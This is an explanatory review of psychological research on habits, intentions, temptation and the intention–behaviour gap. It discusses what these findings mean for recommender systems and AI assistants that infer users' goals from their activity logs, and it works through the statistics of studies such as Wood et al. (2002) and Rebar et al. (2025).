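# Telling a user's goals from their habits, and how assistants should handle the gap between intention and action

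## Habits, intentions and goals, and why an assistant must tell them apart

Recommender systems choose which films, posts or products to show people. AI assistants answer requests and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Both try to suit the person using them, and both rely heavily on records of what that person has done before. This works only to the extent that behaviour is good evidence of what someone wants. Psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that it is, because people do many things out of habit and fail to do many things they fully intend to do.

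Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It mostly works well. The milk never runs out, and the owner occasionally receives a sample of an unfamiliar food and likes it. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and had limited how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos are being eaten and orders more, in larger and larger quantities, until the owner is eating far more than they want to and doubts that the pantry is worth having. Greed does not explain the result, since Kleinberg et al. stipulate that the manufacturer profits only if owners keep liking their pantries. The manufacturer meant the pantry to learn the owner's preferences, but it learned to predict what they would eat.

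Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem because the aim is to infer a state of mind from data that measure only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires the speed of sound in the surrounding water. That speed varies with temperature, pressure and salinity, and physics supplies the formula. Without the formula, collecting more echo times would not reveal the distance. Similarly, another year of eating data would improve the pantry's forecast of Doritos consumption but would not make it any clearer whether the owner wants them in the house. Working that out requires an account of how states of mind produce behaviour.

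*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an earlier version of the example. A party host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine, so the host cannot solve the problem by treating every empty bowl as a poor guide to what guests want. The paper then builds a formal model of engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as clicks or time spent.

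Doritos and potato chips are examples of temptation rather than habit. The owner wants the Doritos while eating them and regrets it later. A habit can run with no craving at all, and Kleinberg et al. list automatic behaviour as a separate reason why actions and preferences diverge. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a study in which people reported how they resisted unwanted behaviour in daily life. Close self-monitoring helped people resist habits but did little against temptations, apparently because it kept their attention on the tempting thing. Distraction worked against temptations but did little to stop habits, which continued without attention.

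### Habit

In psychology, a habit is a learned link between a situation and a response, so that the situation triggers the response with little thought. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything a person does often. A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting alone brings the action to mind. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who automatically reaches for their phone when they get a notification. The trigger does not guarantee the act. If the person is trying to use their phone less, they also have an intention not to reach for it, and they act on whichever impulse is stronger at that moment.

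*Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing how clinicians work, points out that frequent behaviour need not be habitual. Habit is one possible reason people do something often, but a doctor might order the same test twenty times a week and think about it every time.

Wood and her co-authors review their own study of popcorn, which shows the mechanism well. Cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. Those with weaker habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale. When the researchers moved the test to a darkened meeting room and showed music videos, both groups ate more of the fresh popcorn. The habitual eaters did care about taste, but it had little effect on how much they ate in the cinema.

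Some psychologists reject this reading and hold that all action, even habitual action, serves some goal. They suggest that regular cinema-goers may value popcorn as part of the outing. Wood and colleagues answer that such people would then have reported liking the stale popcorn more, which they did not, and that a critic can always propose one more unmeasured goal. The critics replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that this answer dismisses goal-based explanations too easily, and that a finer analysis of their own data supports them. The dispute is still open, but an assistant faces the same difficulty on either view. Suppose a professor walks to his usual entrance although he knows that builders have closed it. The familiar path may have triggered the walk, as the habit account holds, or a leftover goal of using the old door may have outweighed his present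 goal of using the new one, as the goal account holds. In both cases, his route is poor evidence of which door he now means to use.

Habit can prompt a person to start an action (habitual instigation) or carry them through its steps (habitual execution). Gardner and colleagues give the example of taking a shower. For some people, waking up is enough to send them to the shower without any decision. Once the shower is running, each step cues the next, from turning on the hot water to soaking to lathering. Either kind of habit can occur without the other. A person may deliberately decide to shower and then go through the steps with their mind elsewhere, or step in automatically and pay attention afterwards. Someone who wants to shower less often has to work on instigation, while someone who wants shorter showers has to work on execution. In a record of computer use, a fast, unvarying run of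 clicks is a sign of practised execution, but it doesn't show whether the person chose to begin.

### Intentions, goals and preferences

*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* defines a goal as a mental representation of a desired end state. An intention is a self-instruction. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, distinguish intentions to reach an outcome from intentions to perform an action. In the examples from *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, "I intend to get fit" is about an outcome, and intending to exercise at least five times a week is about an action. It is simplest to use "goal" for the outcome and "intention" for the plan to act. The intention–behaviour gap is the shortfall between what people intend to do and what they do.

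Goals are more flexible than habits, which tie one response to one situation. Someone hungry for comfort food can satisfy that goal with pizza, fried chicken or pie. A habit can still fit a goal perfectly. Wood and her co-authors give the example of putting on a seatbelt, which serves safety even though no thought of safety, conscious or otherwise, triggers it.

Revealed preference is economists' term for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In the formal version described in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), an economist uses a person's choices and budget to construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, under which those choices make sense. The assumption is surely right for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but it is much less reliable for retirement savings. At four companies discussed in the paper,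 between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the savings plan six months after hiring when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. It is implausible that changing the default on a form doubled employees' wish to save.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. It can be informative but still reveal little about which concrete features will please them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who reported how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who prized a quality favoured models that other users perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measures of that quality taken from the text.

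An endorsed goal is an aim the person would stand by after thinking about it, whether or not their present behaviour serves it. It differs from both kinds of preference. The pantry owner's endorsed goal is to eat only a few Doritos. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" in a similar sense, to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure this exactly. Beshears and colleagues use the term "normative preferences" for preferences that represent a person's true interests. This is slightly different, because people can think hard about an aim, stand by it, and still be wrong about what is good for them.

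The distinction affects how one reads results about AI. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent that saw the past choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's later choices on average, while one that saw the written instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The advantage of showing over stating is real but small. However, the study measured success by agreement with people's later choices, so an assistant that perfectly predicted someone's snacking would get full marks even if that person wanted to stop.

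### Logs and user models

An interaction log records a person's clicks, purchases, requests, messages and other actions that a system learns from. A user model is what the system has inferred and stored about that person. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that keeps the two separate. Its "observations", such as screenshots, are factual records, and its "propositions" are inferences, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it can infer with confidence 1.0 that the user has an invitation, and with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. In another example, repeated searches for hiking trails in Colorado and visits to outdoor-equipment sites lead to the proposition, with high confidence, that the user enjoys outdoor activities. That guess is sensible, but it infers liking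 from frequency, and the searches might be for a visiting brother. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to exported chat histories, first extracting factual records from the user's messages and then generating hypotheses that go beyond them.

A social media recommender uses its log of the posts a person has liked or interacted with to fit a predictor of which posts they will interact with next, then ranks the feed by the prediction. The user model may be just a set of numbers that makes the predictor accurate, with no explicit record of what the person is trying to do.

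*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of chat assistants' memories, formally describes three steps in how such an assistant works. It updates a store after each session, retrieves material from the store for each new request, and answers using that material. The retrieved material need not be an excerpt from old conversations. According to *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), the system may select, transform or compute over what it has retained, so two requests can produce different pictures of the same user, who sees only the resulting answer or action. A chat assistant has an advantage over a recommender because people tell it things. Its log can include a remark such as "I'm trying to cook more", which a record of clicks can't capture.

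Zhang and colleagues use "habit" differently from psychologists. They mean a behavioural default that has a scope, exceptions and a period of validity, and that the user endorses. These defaults are useful for an assistant to know, but the definition would include a choice the user makes afresh each time after careful thought, and it excludes behaviour the user would disown. Learning a user's "habits" in this sense therefore does not tell an assistant which of them are habits in the psychological sense.

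### What a repeated entry can mean

Suppose a delivery service's log shows that four customers each ordered noodle soup at seven o'clock every Thursday for three months. One is a nurse who comes home from her late shift and has half placed the order before she has thought about dinner. She is glad to have one less thing to decide, so this is a habit she endorses. A teacher orders just as automatically, but he would rather be cooking and would like to drop the habit. A retired accountant reads through the menus each week and decides that the soup is the best meal for the price, so she is repeating a deliberate choice. A student orders the soup because no other hot meal he can afford arrives before his evening job. His circumstances force the repetition, and he may not like noodles.

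The four people have identical records but need different responses. The nurse would welcome automatic reordering, but it would entrench what the teacher wants to stop. The accountant would like to hear about a better soup, and the student would like to hear about anything else that is cheap and quick. A service that classified the student as a noodle lover would keep offering him noodles even after he had found a better-paid job.

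Misreadings of this last sort occur. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested language models on a fictional worker, Alice. She likes Thai and Indian food, but in the scenario she chooses it only once and picks other foods in other circumstances.

A language model working unaided assigned 62% probability to hypotheses that the student prefers plain or comfort food, and under 5% to her true tastes. A version that explicitly worked out which choices each possible preference would lead to assigned 37% to her true tastes. This is one invented case with a model from 2025, but it shows where the error comes from. Economists who infer preferences from choices include the budget in the calculation, but the delivery service's log records only the student's order, not her bank balance.

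People also move between these cases while the log stays the same. Habits form through repetition, and Gardner and his co-authors think strong, lasting intentions usually drive that repetition at first. The accountant may stop reading the menus by spring and happily order out of habit. If she then resolves to eat less salt, she has a habit she wants to drop, but her Thursday entry looks the same.

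Sheeran and Webb describe a way of sorting people by whether they intend to act and whether they then do. "Inclined abstainers", who intend to change their behaviour but don't, account for most of the gap between intention and behaviour. In a log of actions, they look the same as people who never had the intention. Two customers who have never opened a running app have the same empty record, even if one has resolved every Sunday for a year to start. A chat assistant might be able to tell them apart, but only if the would-be runner had mentioned the intention.

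## How much of everyday behaviour is habit

How much a log can mislead an assistant depends partly on how much of the logged behaviour was triggered by habit. People often quote 43% as the habitual share of daily life, and since 2025 news reports have put it at about two-thirds. Both figures come from studies in which researchers interrupted people during ordinary days and asked what they were doing. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things as habit. An assistant also needs to know how often people meant to do the things they did out of habit, which neither figure measures.

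### The diary studies behind the 43%

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave undergraduates at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They also rated how often they had done the same thing in the past month and how regularly they did it in the same place. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if a student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location".

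In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for one day and recorded a single behaviour at each chime. Habits made up 35% of the recorded behaviours. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and recorded everything they were doing at each chime, and the share rose to 43%. The researchers had expected a rise. A student who is revising and drinking tea but can list only one will probably list the revising, because it takes more attention.

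The 43% figure also depends on how students spend their time. Habits made up 88% of entries about washing, dressing and appearance and 81% of those about going to bed or waking, but only 46% of those about eating and drinking and 32% of those about schoolwork. About a third of all entries were about schoolwork, so the overall figure might be quite different for people who have left university.

Wood, Quinn and Kashy tested whether the behaviour they defined as habit was automatic by having two raters judge whether each student's thoughts matched what the student was doing. During habits, students were thinking about something else 60% of the time in the first study and 51% in the second, compared with 29% and 36% during other behaviour. The difference also appeared within watching television and within driving, which students did about equally often as habits and as non-habits, so it is not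 simply because habitual activities tend to be easy.

A wandering mind is better evidence about how someone carries out a behaviour than about how they started it, since a student who daydreams through a television programme may have thought carefully about whether to switch it on. The students did report thinking less before starting their habits, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but they gave those ratings from memory at a follow-up session.

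The definition also misclassifies some cases. It counts a canteen lunch as a habit even if someone reconsiders it every day before choosing the same thing, and it excludes the noodles that the nurse orders automatically every Thursday, because once a week is too seldom. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, a paper on measuring differences between people's habits, proposes testing instead how regularly a person does something when it is possible. By that test, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights whenever one leaves a room. The test would include the nurse's order, but it would still count the reconsidered lunch as a habit.

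### Behaviour that is both automatic and intended

For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) sent 105 adults in the UK and Australia six prompts a day for seven days. Each time, participants described what they were doing, rated how automatically they had started it (instigation) and how automatically they were carrying it out (execution), and reported whether it was intentional. Gardner, Phillips and Judah had separated instigation from execution in *Habitual Instigation and Habitual Execution*, but previous estimates had not made this distinction. Habit instigated 65% of behaviours and helped to execute 88%, and 76% matched an intention.

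The 88% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because nearly every action meets the definition. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the paper counted an action as habitually executed if habit made any part of it easier. Jogging along an unfamiliar route would count, because the jogger watches for each turning but doesn't have to think about moving their legs. The 65% figure matters more to an assistant because it concerns whether the person decided to begin.

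The difference between 43% and 65% does not show a trend, because the studies measured different things in different groups. The 2002 researchers counted behaviour repeated in one place, which an observer could in principle check. Rebar and colleagues counted behaviour that felt automatic, which only the person can report and which may include something they do once a month. The participants in the first study were American students, while those in the second were adults aged 18 to 73. The 65% figure may also undercount the smallest habits, such as locking a door, because they are usually over before anyone can answer a text message.

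*Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice* (2025), a University of Surrey press release, reports that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with intention. If this figure and the totals of 65% and 76% all describe the same set of behaviours, subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit triggered it | 46% | 19% | 65% |
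| Habit did not trigger it | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Silicon Canals' report of the same study also gives 30% for behaviour that was intended but not habitual, but it gives about 17% for behaviour that was habitual and unintended, two points lower than the table. The lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) reports that one sixth of behaviours were started by habit, executed by habit and out of line with the person's goals. This definition excludes behaviours that habit started but did not carry through, which could account for the two-point difference.

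A fourth figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, an article for general readers, says that people intended 67% of the actions they "initiated or performed out of habit". That group makes up at least 88% of all actions, so if a third of it were unintended, at least 29% of all actions would be unintended. The study's total is only 24%. The 67% is probably a share of all actions, which would fit the other figures.

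According to the table, people intended about 71% of the behaviour that habit triggered (46 out of 65) and about 86% of the rest (30 out of 35). Habit is therefore only weak evidence that a behaviour was unintended. It triggered 79% of unintended behaviours and 61% of intended ones, so learning that habit triggered an action multiplies the odds that it was unintended by only about 1.3. If an assistant learned that a user opens the news every morning out of habit, and that behaviour were typical of the study, the chance that the user had not intended it would rise from 24% to 29%.

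People can intend to do something without endorsing it as a goal. A smoker may plan a cigarette after lunch and also wish to give up. Some of the 46% and some of the 30% must be of this kind, because people also do things deliberately that they would not defend on reflection. The table does not show what share of habits people would stand by, but it suggests that habit alone is weak evidence that someone would disown what they are doing. The figures also average over everything from commuting to childcare, and the proportions could be quite different for the few activities that a delivery service or a video feed handles.

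The students in the 2002 study rated their habits as less important to their personal goals than their other behaviour, by 0.72 of a point on a five-point scale, and were less likely to feel proud of them. These ratings don't necessarily mean that the habits conflicted with the students' intentions, since people can fully intend to brush their teeth without regarding it as important to their goals. An assistant that took low importance as a sign of an unwanted habit would misjudge many harmless routines.

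Sorting users into habitual and deliberate types would not help much either. In *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024) analysed replies from what appear to be the same 105 people. More than two-thirds of the variation in habit strength was between different moments in the same person's week, rather than between people. People acted slightly more out of habit when they were sleepier than usual, but momentary sleepiness explained only about 2% of the variation. According to Rebar, only two participants said they always acted intentionally and never out of habit.

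### Whether people can report their own habits

All of the 2025 figures are based on self-reports. To measure instigation, McLaurin and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far the decision to act was something "I did automatically" and something "I did without thinking", then averaged the two ratings. Both items come from the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, a four-item scale that is among the most widely used measures of habit.

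It is awkward to ask people to report on a process that runs without their attention. Defenders of the scale reply that people are reporting its symptoms. They may not observe a cue triggering an action, but they can notice afterwards that they never decided to do it. This seems reasonable, but an action can feel automatic for reasons other than habit, and the scale has no items about cues or about whether the person learned the action through repetition. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* recommends including the situation in the question, so that people rate whether doing X in context Y is automatic.

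Whether a behaviour counts as a habit can depend on the measure used. *Reflecting on non-reflective action* is a study in which students thought aloud while completing habit scales. They travelled to university by public transport on an average of 4.7 days a week, but their average automaticity score for the journey was 3.24 out of 7, below the midpoint. Measures that combined frequency with place or time of day indicated a stronger habit. The students may have had a commuting habit that they didn't notice, or they may have travelled often because they had to attend lectures.

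The 65% also depends on where the researchers drew the line between habitual and not habitual. The average instigation rating in McLaurin and colleagues' data was 4.34 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.85. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 57% of them would be above 4 but only about 36% above 5. These percentages are rough because real ratings won't fit the curve exactly, but a one-point change in the cut-off could move the estimate by as much as the gap between the 2002 and 2025 estimates.

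The sample also has limitations. The researchers recruited through social media posts, 71% of the participants were women, and all had volunteered to answer six messages a day in return for a voucher. Volunteers tend to be more conscientious than average, and Silicon Canals notes that conscientious people form habits more readily. They may also be better than most people at aligning their habits with their plans, which would inflate the 46%.

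The rating of intention is probably the weakest of the measurements, partly because accounts of the question differ. Rebar says people were asked how much they had wanted to do what they were doing, while Young says they were asked how far the action fitted an existing plan or goal. The smoker could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A person might also say yes because of a plan they made months ago and had not thought about that day.

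The timing of the question may also have affected the answers. Participants were already in the middle of the action when they were asked, and someone who finds themselves making toast may conclude that they must have meant to. Wood, Quinn and Kashy suspected a similar problem in research on intentions generally. They suggested that people infer their intentions from what they usually do, which would make reported intention match past behaviour even where intention had not caused that behaviour.

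If one in five of the behaviours in the "habitual and intended" cell had no prior intention behind it, the intended share of habit-triggered behaviour would fall from 71% to 57%. The odds multiplier would rise from 1.3 to about 1.5, which is still weak evidence. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody has measured the true one, but an error of that size would not change the main conclusion.

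### Explaining habits by moods and needs

Experiments give some reason to think that people overlook habit when they explain what they do. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested this in an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants first recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, to influence their mood. They then practised pressing two keys, and some got far more practice with the key that would later mean "no". Finally, the researchers asked them to help by completing more trials, and they answered by pressing one of the keys.

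Participants who had practised the "no" key heavily refused more often than those who had practised both keys equally. Because the researchers controlled how much each person practised, the experiment shows that practice caused some of the refusals. When asked why they had answered that way, people tended to cite their mood, although the key practice had affected their answers far more. A sceptic could object that pressing a familiar key by reflex is a slip, not really a decision about helping. That is a fair objection to applying the result to everyday life, but it weakens the finding about explanations less, since people who had slipped still attributed their answer to their mood.

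In the second study, Mazar and Wood asked 112 American college students who drank coffee what led them to drink it, and the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit. The students then recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and habit predicted when they drank coffee as well as tiredness did. People still underrated habit when they were offered money for accurate explanations, and they made the same mistake about other people's behaviour. Their mistake about others suggests that poor access to one's own mind is not the only cause. People seem to share a general theory that actions come from feelings and wishes, and they apply it to themselves and to others.

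Part of the coffee study's measure of habit came from the students' own reports of how often they drank coffee in a given setting and how automatic it felt. Those reports predicted their behaviour, so the students could describe the signs of habit reasonably well, but they went wrong when they had to say what caused the behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about the ratings of automaticity in the 2025 study. It is less reassuring about the ratings of intention, because rating an intention is closer to explaining why one acted.

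Taking such explanations at face value can lead to the wrong remedy. Wood and Mazar's *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower* describes someone who believes they drink coffee because they are tired, and so tries to cut down by going to bed earlier. Going to bed earlier would not remove the habit. An assistant would make the same mistake if it asked this person for a reason, stored "drinks coffee when tired" and suggested an earlier night, and the user would fully agree with the suggestion.

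### How repetition builds a habit, and how long it takes

Repetition strengthens the link between a setting and an action, and also seems to bind the action's steps together. Wood, Quinn and Kashy mention a study of rats learning a maze. Once the rats had learned the route, activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in habit, was concentrated at the beginning and end of the run. The rats seemed to have stored the whole run as one unit, which may be how habits are carried out. People can also acquire a response through repetition without intending to, as a by-product of doing something else.

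The most familiar estimate of how long a habit takes to form is 66 days, from research by Phillippa Lally and her colleagues at University College London. Brown (2026) summarises the research in *Missing a single day didn't significantly set back the forming of a new habit*. One missed day in a user's log is therefore poor evidence that a forming habit has collapsed.

A later review, *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), pooled 20 studies of health behaviours with 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies reported how long habits took to form. Their medians were 59 to 66 days, their means were 106 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. About half of the people formed the habit within roughly two months, but the much higher means imply that a minority took far longer. Habits that people practised in the morning or had chosen for themselves were generally stronger.

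Eleven of the review's 20 studies had a high risk of bias, and the review relied on the same kind of self-report scales to measure habit. The behaviours were also ones health researchers wanted to encourage, such as flossing, drinking water and exercising. These studies provide little evidence about how quickly a person starts opening a video app without thinking, a behaviour that is rewarded immediately and can be repeated many times a day.

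The number of repetitions does not reliably show whether an action is a habit either. Animals trained more on an action are more likely to do it out of habit. *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially associated with automaticity and routine* reports that human experiments have not shown the same clear relationship, which raises the possibility that personality matters as much as practice. The four customers who ordered noodle soup every Thursday for three months each did so about 13 times. If only repetitions mattered, a typical person would need more than a year of Thursdays to form the habit, while the fastest people in the review would have formed it within a month.

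## How well intentions predict action

Strong intentions usually drive the early repetitions that build a habit, but many people who form an intention never act on it. In studies of exercise, nearly half of those who intend to be active do not follow through. An assistant will often be wrong if it assumes that people will do what they say they intend to do, or that people who do not act lack the goal.

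### What the correlations show

Most of the evidence comes from studies that ask people what they intend to do and later check what they did. Researchers summarise the result as a correlation, which is 0 when intention and behaviour have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. A 2002 synthesis by Sheeran, cited by Sheeran and Webb, combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53. If half of a group intended to do something and half of the group did it, a correlation of 0.53 would mean that about three-quarters of the intenders acted, compared with about a quarter of everyone else.

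More recent averages are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, put the correlation at 0.42 across 465 studies. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 in 92 studies with 47,548 participants. In the half-and-half group, either value would mean that about 70% of intenders and 30% of the others acted. The exercise results also varied widely, with a correlation of 0.04 in one sample of Chinese adults and 0.77 in one of teenagers in Singapore, so the average is a poor guide to any one group, let alone any one person.

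Part of the correlation may arise because people report intending to do what they already do. Conner and Norman report that the correlation falls to 0.22 when researchers control for past behaviour. That adjustment may go too far, since the past behaviour may itself have come from an intention the person still holds.

Most of these studies also rely on self-reported behaviour, and someone who has said they will exercise may be inclined to remember doing so. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, intention and people's sense of control over the behaviour together explained 26% of the variation in self-reported physical activity, but only 12% when researchers measured the activity objectively. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, pooled 267 studies and also found that intention predicted self-reported behaviour better than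 objectively measured behaviour. An assistant that reads a step counter should therefore expect intentions to predict less than correlations based on self-reports suggest.

Other measurement problems make intentions look less predictive than they are. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, point out that researchers may ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count their minutes of exercise in a single week. Someone could keep to that intention and still exercise little that week.

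### What experiments add

A correlation between intention and action cannot show that intending to act causes people to act. Living next to a swimming pool, for instance, could make someone both keener to swim and more likely to do it. Researchers address this by randomly assigning some people to a treatment that strengthens their intentions, then comparing their later behaviour with a control group's. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise much alike.

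In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments on whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the treated and control groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

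The effects were smaller for exercise. McDermott (2016) contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, in which treatments raised exercise intentions by d = 0.45 and exercise by only d = 0.15. The average treated person had a stronger intention to exercise than about 67% of the control group and exercised more than about 56% of them.

Experiments and correlational studies roughly agree on how strongly intention affects behaviour, although reviewers often conclude that the effect is much weaker in experiments. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* compares experimental effects, expressed as correlations of 0.08 to 0.18, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 from non-experimental studies. This comparison is misleading because the lower figures measure how far the treatments changed behaviour, and the treatments had changed intentions by less than one standard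 deviation. Dividing the change in behaviour by the change in intention is fairer, and gives about 0.55 for behaviour in general (0.36 ÷ 0.66) and 0.33 for exercise (0.15 ÷ 0.45). If the correlations of 0.53 for behaviour in general and 0.41 for exercise were entirely causal, the ratios would be about the same as the correlations.

Dividing averages in this way is crude, and the treatments may have changed behaviour by other routes, such as making people more confident. If so, intention would explain less of the change in behaviour. But the experiments give good reason to think that strengthening intentions changes behaviour, and that the change in behaviour is only about a third to a half as large as the change in intention.

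### Intenders who do not act

A correlation doesn't show how many people are inclined abstainers, who intend to act but don't. In *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), Rhodes and de Bruijn pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants. Of all participants, 42% intended to exercise at the level public-health guidelines recommend and did so, while 36% intended to and did not. Another 21% neither intended to nor did, and 2% did so without intending to. An updated analysis from 2023 covered 25 samples and 29,600 people:

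| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to | 4.2% | 26.0% |

The intention–behaviour gap is the share of intenders who did not follow through, which the update reports as 47.6%. The table's figures give 46.0% (33.0 out of 71.7), and its four cells add up to 101.9%. Both discrepancies probably arise because the researchers averaged each figure separately across the samples.

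In the 2013 analysis, about 54% of intenders acted (42 out of 78), as did about 9% of non-intenders (2 out of 23). *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives these rates as 42% and 2%, but those are shares of all participants. In the update, about 14% of non-intenders acted (4.2 out of 30.2).

How strongly people intend to act also matters. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* includes data on almost 1,000 adults who rated their intention to do the recommended amount of exercise from 1 to 7. A month later, they reported whether they had done it in all four weeks. Nobody who had answered 1 or 2 had succeeded, but 17% of those at the neutral midpoint had, as had 28% at 5, 33% at 6 and 51% at 7. The jump between 6 and 7 suggests that an assistant would lose useful information if it stored "will definitely go" and "will probably go" as the same intention. The jump also shows why a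 single correlation can mislead. In *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner (2019) warn that the usual analyses assume a straight-line relationship, with behaviour equally scattered at every level of intention, though either assumption may be wrong.

Even people with the strongest intentions vary a great deal in how often they act on them. *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?* (Conner and Norman, 2024) reports a study in which 392 members of a university sports centre rated their intention to exercise there at least three times a week. Swipe-card records showed that the 127 who gave the highest possible rating averaged 2.9 visits a week over the next two weeks, twice the average for the whole sample. This nearly matched their intention, but the standard deviation was 2.6 visits, so many came much less often and others much more.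 Although everyone in this group had reported the same intention, their visits in the three weeks before the questionnaire helped predict who would come.

### Why intentions fail

Some intentions fail because people change their minds. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that, across seven studies, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were unstable. If someone drops a plan on Tuesday, a study that asked about it on Monday will count their inaction on Wednesday as a failure, even though they did what they then intended. Such changes are common. In two studies that Jekauc and colleagues cite, about 50% and 71% of the variation in exercise intentions was within the same person over time, rather than between people. A user may drop an intention within days of mentioning it, even if the goal behind it remains.

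People also often attribute missed tasks to changed plans. Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026), in *Why do we forget?*, had 102 distance-learning students in Switzerland list two non-routine tasks each evening for the next day, then report whether they had done them. They did not complete 31% of the 1,823 tasks. For 34% of the missed tasks, they chose changed priorities or rescheduling as the reason. They blamed lack of time for 17%, tiredness or low motivation for 15%, and forgetting for only about 10% (14% in a second dataset).

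These reasons are self-reported, and people may be unable to tell whether they postponed a task or forgot it. The list of reasons also omitted habit, which people tend to overlook when they explain what they do. Still, the low figure for forgetting matters to assistant designers, because reminders are the easiest help to offer but don't give people more time. Students who used reminders were no more likely to complete their tasks, but this doesn't show that reminders are useless, because students may have set them for the tasks they expected to miss.

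People can forget to act on an intention within seconds. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay. When the researchers divided participants' attention, 24% forgot.

Difficulty also widens the gap. The Swiss students completed fewer of the tasks they had rated as hard. Across 36 tests in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, the link between intention and behaviour was about 30% stronger among people who felt highly in control of the behaviour than among those who felt little control. Some studies also find a weaker link among poorer people, possibly because acting on the same intention takes more effort when money, time and facilities are scarce. An assistant would be wrong to treat their inaction as a lack of interest when they may lack the means to act.

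Goals also compete with one another. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, a systematic review by Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), identified low conflict between goals as one condition that affects whether people act on their intentions to exercise. People may not notice the conflict. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, prompting the goal of moving fast undermined participants' intentions to drive safely. In another study, people who worried about a psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they strongly intended to go. Other people lose track of a goal because they avoid checking their progress, which Sheeran and Webb call "The Ostrich Problem". Few people, for example, regularly look at their bank balance or record what they eat.

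### Whether habit weakens the link

Psychologists disagree about whether intentions matter less once a habit has formed. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, argued that they do. They expected habit to take over when people often repeat an action in a stable setting, and intention to be the better guide when people act rarely or in varied settings and so have to think. Their meta-analysis supported this, finding that intention predicted behaviour less well for activities such as attending class or drinking alcohol than for voting or giving blood.

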